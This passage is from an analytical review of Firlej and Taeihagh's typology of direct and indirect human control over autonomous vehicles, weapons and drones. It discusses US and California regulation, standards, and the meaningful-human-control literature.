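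Congress could override many of the state rules. The SELF DRIVE Act would set federal safety standards, allow cars without manual controls and preempt state laws on self-driving vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). A House panel advanced it 12 to 11 in February 2026. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Debbie Dingell, one of the bill's two original sponsors, withdrew her sponsorship and voted against it. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, had objected that the draft would let companies deploy cars commercially without even a minimal federal safety evaluation.

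A second bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, would create a federal framework for self-driving trucks and other large commercial vehicles. It passed a House committee 62 to 2 in May, according to the Office of Congressman Vince Fong in *Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee* (2026). Sidley Austin notes in *The BUILD America 250 Act* that the bill wouldn't cover most robotaxis. After the Zoox decision, Baker Donelson thought efforts in Congress had stalled for the time being.

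### What remote staff may do in California

In April 2026 California replaced the loosely defined role of remote operator with two roles. A remote driver performs some or all of the driving in real time, including steering and braking. A remote assistant gives the car information, advice or a new goal, and the car continues to drive itself. If a fallen tree blocks the road, an assistant might tell the car to take another street, while a remote driver could steer it around the tree.

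Companies don't have to use remote drivers. But remote drivers and assistants must both be able to immobilise the car and bring it to a controlled stop, according to the California State Assembly. A human must now be able to override the car, if only by stopping it, so Firlej and Taeihagh's description of California fits the 2026 rules better than the rules they wrote about.

This override would be of little use in an emergency like the one in Tempe, where a remote assistant would have had at most six seconds to notice the problem and act. It is more useful when cars are stuck or in the way. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and were once kept on hold for 53 minutes. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer such calls within 30 seconds.

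Remote staff in California need a valid driving licence, but the DMV accepts foreign ones, so staff can work abroad. Zoox's federal exemption doesn't allow its remote staff to do so. Remote drivers of heavy vehicles can drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, a limit that doesn't apply to remote drivers of robotaxis.

California requires companies to test light vehicles for 50,000 miles with a safety driver before testing without one, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules now define the driver's job more precisely, as monitoring the road, the vehicle and the automated system, and being able to take over immediately. The DMV can also order a company to put a test driver or support staff back in its cars, whereas before it could only suspend or revoke the company's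 permit. These rules fit Firlej and Taeihagh's view that states treat the human as a safety backup.

The DMV has stopped requiring reports of every "disengagement", which included each time a test driver switched off the automated system for safety. It explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the reports gave little insight into safety because they covered routine and precautionary interventions. Companies now report only cases where a driver takes over because the system has failed. That may be a better measure of safety, but researchers have lost a public record of how often humans stepped in.

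Firlej and Taeihagh's four groups are still a useful list of options, but they no longer reliably show which states have chosen which. California requires a driver in the seat for early tests and remote staff for cars without a driver. The lists of other states date from 2018 or earlier, and legislatures often revise these laws. Texas isn't among the examples, although according to California State Assembly figures, most crashes that self-driving companies report to NHTSA happen in California, Arizona and Texas. If Congress passes the SELF DRIVE Act with its preemption clause, states may lose much of their power to choose among the four approaches.

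## Does the typology of direct and indirect control hold up, and who has used it?

Firlej and Taeihagh combine their findings on weapons and cars into one general table. It lists three types of direct control, which people exercise while a machine runs, and two types of indirect control, which they build in beforehand.

| Type of control | Who operates | Who can intervene | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
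| Human in the loop (direct) | Human | Human | A qualified operator who is actively present; a system that completes tasks within the time the operator intended |
| Human on the loop (direct) | System | Human | An operator with the right credentials; a manual override that lets the operator take control at any time |
| Remote control (direct) | System or human | Human | A link to a qualified operator; two-way communication; monitoring information |
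| Design control as default (indirect) | System | System or human | Software testing; compliance with the law; malfunction alerts; wireless communication and location technology; a data recorder; operator credentials |
| Control by "ethical code" (indirect) | System | System | Everything required for design control, plus ethical guidelines for developers |

The five types overlap. Remote control describes where the operator is, and Firlej and Taeihagh accept that a remote operator can be in the loop or on it. A pilot who steers a military drone from another continent is in the loop, while one who watches it follow a route is on the loop. Design control overlaps with all the other types. A car with a safety driver, for example, also needs tested software. A regulator would have to put most machines under several types, so the table works better as a checklist than as a classification.

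### A delivery drone with a remote supervisor

Suppose a drone flies itself from a warehouse to a customer's garden while someone in an office watches it and several other drones. That person can intervene from a distance, so this is on-the-loop remote control. The drone also needs design control, because it has to land safely by itself if the radio link fails.

A drone is harder to classify if its supervisor can't fly it. The US Federal Aviation Administration has proposed drone rules, Part 108, that would prohibit manual control but let supervisors send altitude or emergency commands, according to Autonomy Global's *Drone Policy Update*. Such a drone could meet every requirement in the table for remote control, since an override isn't one of them. But it would fail the requirement for a human on the loop, because nobody could take control of it. That is an odd result, since a supervisor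 who can order a drone to land can clearly intervene.

The table doesn't separate people who can take over a machine's task from people who can only stop it or give it a new instruction. California's 2026 rules for robotaxis do, by distinguishing remote drivers from remote assistants. The distinction matters for training, because a supervisor who only sends commands to an aircraft doesn't need manual flying skills but must still know when landing is more dangerous than flying on.

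Drone regulation also provides some evidence against Firlej and Taeihagh's view that "autonomy" is too vague to regulate with. The EU defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot can't intervene, and Australia's definition is nearly the same, as Nawaz (2022) pointed out in *Autonomy*. These definitions are clear and are based on what the human can do, but they are crude. The supervised delivery drone and a drone that someone flies with a joystick both count as non-autonomous, because a human can intervene. *Regulating Autonomy in Civilian Drones* (Nawaz, 2024) criticises this all-or-nothing approach for ignoring the levels in between. Firlej and Taeihagh's table does separate the two drones, by who flies them.

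### Standards for operators, for testing and for the combination

Firlej and Taeihagh recommend technical standards as the main way to put the typology into practice. They describe rules as the most rigid legal norms, and standards as guidelines that a recognised body approves by consensus, which makes them easier to adapt as technology changes. They want US departments to clarify their position on the AI standards that international bodies such as ISO and IEEE are writing, and to speed up work on standards where none exist.

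Their typology divides that work into three parts:

- Standards for indirect control would cover how to measure, test and certify what a machine can do, especially when something fails. They would also include a certification programme for ethics.
- Standards for direct control would cover the qualifications of operators and supervisors, the way an override works, and communications equipment. Firlej and Taeihagh thought that the main standards bodies had neglected this area.
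- Interoperability standards would fit direct and indirect control together. Some of this is technical, such as making communications and databases compatible, and some concerns how people work with the machine and with each other.

The interoperability standards are the most valuable part of the recommendation. If one person supervises 20 delivery drones and each needs three minutes of attention an hour, the supervisor has 60 minutes of work every hour, and one drone has to wait whenever two need help at once. The arrangement would be unsafe even if every drone passed its tests and the supervisor held the right licence. A standard covering the drones and supervisor together could limit how many drones one person watches.

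*Human-controllable AI* (2025) suggests reducing the speed or scope of a system's decisions until human supervisors can keep up. This is a design measure, but its purpose is to make direct control possible.

EU drone law shows why the combination needs attention. The EU has separate regulations for how people operate drones and how manufacturers design them. *Towards regulating human oversight* (Nawaz, 2025) identifies problems for human oversight in both, as well as in the rules on drone traffic. A supervisor can use only the information and commands that a designer has provided. In a seminar paper at the University of Oslo, Nawaz argued that the rules should cover designers more explicitly.

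The recommendation on ethics is weaker. Firlej and Taeihagh want certification to cover transparency, accountability and algorithmic bias, and point to an IEEE programme on these subjects. But by an "ethical code" they mean choices such as whether a car with failed brakes should swerve, and a carmaker could be transparent, accountable and free of bias without making any such choice.

Firlej and Taeihagh also call for "foundational standards", meaning agreed definitions, because new AI standards were appearing without a shared vocabulary. This is a little awkward, since they want to get away from arguments about definitions. The typology could supply some of the vocabulary, but its terms would need to be clarified first.

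### Where the tables and the text disagree

In the text, Firlej and Taeihagh use both "finger on the button" and "hands on the wheel" to mean having a human on the loop, and they distinguish "hands on the wheel" from actively driving. But in their separate tables for weapons and cars, they put human-in-the-loop control under those headings. So someone driving an ordinary car comes under a heading that they reserve in the text for people who can take over from the car.

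The mix-up also affects the requirements. In the text, Directive 3000.09's time limit on engagements is part of the "finger on the button", but the tables list it as a requirement for a human in the loop. It makes little sense there, because a person in constant physical control already decides when to stop. A machine that acts by itself does need a limit, so the requirement belongs with human-on-the-loop control, or perhaps with design control, since the weapon has to stop itself.

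The loop phrases probably made this mistake easier to make. Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, trace them to control engineering and machine learning, and find a tension between the human as a component and the human as an overseer. A person squeezing a drill's trigger (a component) and a safety driver (an overseer) need different skills and fail in different ways.

Testing and legal compliance appear in both case studies, but most of the requirements for design control come from state vehicle laws: malfunction alerts, location technology, a data recorder and the operator's credentials. These don't transfer well to weapons. A weapon that transmits its location may help the enemy destroy it. Even for cars, a data recorder helps investigators after a crash but doesn't help anyone control the car, and a driving licence isn't a design feature.

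Firlej and Taeihagh's definition of design control comes from weapons policy. They define it as giving a system the capabilities that let operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from the weapons directive. They found no state that required this of cars. A regulator who followed the general table would get a machine that is tested, lawful and easy to trace, but its operator may have no basis for judging anything. The general table also omits the weapons table's entry for tactics, techniques and procedures, which would naturally include guidance on when to use a veto.

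### Is trust a kind of control?

Firlej and Taeihagh also describe indirect control as the level of trust one can have in a system's performance. This is a mistake, because people can trust things they don't control. An airline passenger may trust the autopilot completely and have no influence over it. Calvert (2025), citing the researcher Merel Ekelhof, similarly argues in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* that military operators need to trust their superiors and their systems, but that trusting a system isn't the same as exercising meaningful control over it.

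McFarland, in *Reconciling Trust and Control*, describes a model in which the aim is to match a user's trust to the AI's trustworthiness. A soldier who stops trusting a weapon after learning that it is unreliable has met that aim, but the weapon is no more under control than before.

Testing and legal review count as control because the people who carry them out can reject a design, restrict its use or send it back for changes. Firlej and Taeihagh's examples of indirect control mostly fit this description, so the category holds up, but it needs a different definition.

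Other researchers also accept that control can be indirect. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) write that people don't have to monitor an AI continuously or approve each of its decisions, but they set conditions on what the human must be capable of. Firlej and Taeihagh set no minimum, so their typology can be used to identify what kind of control people have over a machine, but not to judge whether they have enough. A weapon that nobody can stop after launch would still be under indirect human control in their sense if it had passed its tests and legal review.

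### Is an "ethical code" human control?

Control by "ethical code" is the strangest entry in the table, because the system both operates and intervenes. But Firlej and Taeihagh call it "particularly human" because people deliberately choose the moral guidance that the machine follows. For example, someone may have decided years before a car's brakes fail that it shouldn't swerve into a bystander, even though there is no time for a human decision during the failure.

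That is a fair reason, but it applies to much more than ethics. Engineers also set a car's following distance and the confidence level at which its software classifies a shape as a pedestrian. These choices probably affect more lives than any rule for unavoidable crashes. If a deliberate choice is enough for human control, these engineering choices count too, and the "ethical code" is one part of design control.

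Choosing a rule also isn't enough if the machine doesn't follow it. In *Governance of artificial intelligence*, Taeihagh (2021) warns that systems that learn from data may come into conflict with the ethical rules their programmers gave them.

The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) gives the best defence of this kind of control. He argues that soldiers can control a weapon they cannot recall by setting limits in advance on how it operates and what it may attack. Used this way, the weapon extends its user's will. Wood contrasts such weapons with systems to which people hand over the decision itself.

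Wood's distinction would improve the table. A car that follows a rule somebody chose, such as never steering towards a person who wasn't in danger, extends the will of whoever chose the rule. A car that learned how to behave in crashes from driving data, without anyone deciding what it should do, doesn't extend anyone's will. The table requires only that manufacturers have ethical guidelines for their developers, and the manufacturers of both cars might have them.

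The argument is still more convincing for weapons than for cars, because a commander sets limits for a particular mission and knows something about the place and the people there, while a programmer makes one choice for millions of journeys.

### Responsibility and the whole system

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer what the typology lacks, a standard that a machine can fail. Their account has two conditions:

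- **Tracking:** the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** it must be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person who understands what it can do and recognises their own responsibility for it.

Firlej and Taeihagh give the example of a 2016 crash in which a car in autonomous mode mistook a white truck for sky, and the car's driver died. A human was on the loop under the typology, because the driver could have braked. But control failed under the tracking condition, because the car didn't respond to an obvious reason to stop. Whether the tracing condition was met depends on whether the driver, or anyone else, understood that the car could make such a mistake.

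These conditions are harder to enforce than a requirement for an override, because an inspector can easily check whether a car has a brake pedal but not whether the car responds to human reasons.

Wood thinks the tracking condition is too strict. His example is a smart thermostat that learns to keep its owner comfortable. When the owner wears a thick sweater, the thermostat cools the room, which may make a visiting colleague with a medical condition ill. The thermostat doesn't respond to this reason to keep the room warm, but Wood says the owner still controls it and has forgotten a duty to the colleague. Wood is probably right about the thermostat, but a regulator who wants to protect the colleague needs to know more than that somebody chose the settings.

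Calvert tries to make meaningful human control more practical, partly by spreading it among several people and organisations. Humans and machines may share control while a system runs, and the teams that design and own it need clear lines of responsibility. Firlej and Taeihagh's table refers to the controller only as "human". If a delivery drone hits someone because an alert reached its supervisor too late, the table can't show whether the supervisor, the delivery company or the manufacturer controlled the part that went wrong.

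Crootof, Kaminski and Price take a different approach in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), a law review article. They warn lawmakers not to add a human to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses on the assumption that the pair will automatically have the strengths of both. They argue that the law should regulate the human and the machine as one system, because working together creates problems of its own. They also want lawmakers to decide what the human is for, since a supervisor who is supposed to correct errors needs time and information that one who is there to take the blame does not.

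Firlej and Taeihagh come close to this view when they describe direct control as an integral part of a "socio-technical system", and their interoperability standards would serve the same purpose. But their table lists separate requirements for the operator and the machine, and none for how well the two work together. Crootof and her co-authors provide a better starting point for someone drafting a rule on overrides. The table is more useful for checking which kinds of control an existing set of rules leaves out.

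The EU's AI Act combines direct and indirect control. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) examined drafts of the Act's Article 14, on human oversight. Designers would have to build systems so that overseers could understand their limits, override their decisions and interrupt them. Laux found these design measures vague and saw little in the article about what makes oversight effective. The European Parliament's version added that humans shouldn't interfere if this would increase the risks or harm performance. This is an attempt at the guidance on overrides that Firlej and Taeihagh couldn't find in US weapons rules, though an overseer may not know which choice is riskier until afterwards.

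### Who has used it?

Citations of the article are easier to find than uses of its typology. In *Governance of artificial intelligence*, Taeihagh cites it with two other works to support the point that AI may reduce human control over decisions in areas such as caregiving and military combat. The article doesn't study caregiving, and Taeihagh doesn't mention direct or indirect control in that passage. Three pages later, Taeihagh writes that humans are "no longer in control" of systems that learn their own rules, and so can't always bear responsibility for them. The typology would have been useful here, because the people who test and approve such a system still have indirect control over it.

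Cools and Maathuis (2024) list the article in the references of *Trust or Bust*. The article is relevant to their subject, trust in autonomous weapons, but listing it doesn't show that they used the five types.

The article is also part of a special issue on disruptive technologies, for which Taeihagh and colleagues wrote the editorial. Editorials usually introduce every article in an issue, so a mention there would be weak evidence of the article's influence.

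Taeihagh's later work doesn't always use the typology. *Addressing Policy Challenges of Disruptive Technologies* (Taeihagh, 2023), which introduces another special issue, doesn't cite the article, but it summarises a study by Pande and Taeihagh of how Singapore regulates autonomous vehicles, drones, industrial robots and care robots. Singapore's measures include mandatory human supervision, a stopping mechanism and a designated party responsible for control. Sorting them into direct and indirect control would have tested the typology on two more kinds of robot and a different government.

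Firlej also wrote a book chapter on the US Department of State, *The problematisation of human control over lethal autonomous weapons* (2022). The chapter is a sign of Firlej's continuing interest in human control, but not of wider use of the typology.

There is little sign that independent researchers have used the typology to classify another machine or to draft a standard. Wood defends something very like indirect control, but builds on the literature about "meaningful human control" and doesn't cite the article. According to Wood, the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons now prefers the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", but the idea is much the same. Most of this research is organised around the phrase "meaningful human control", which Firlej and Taeihagh didn't use. That may be one reason so few people working on the same problem have taken up their typology.
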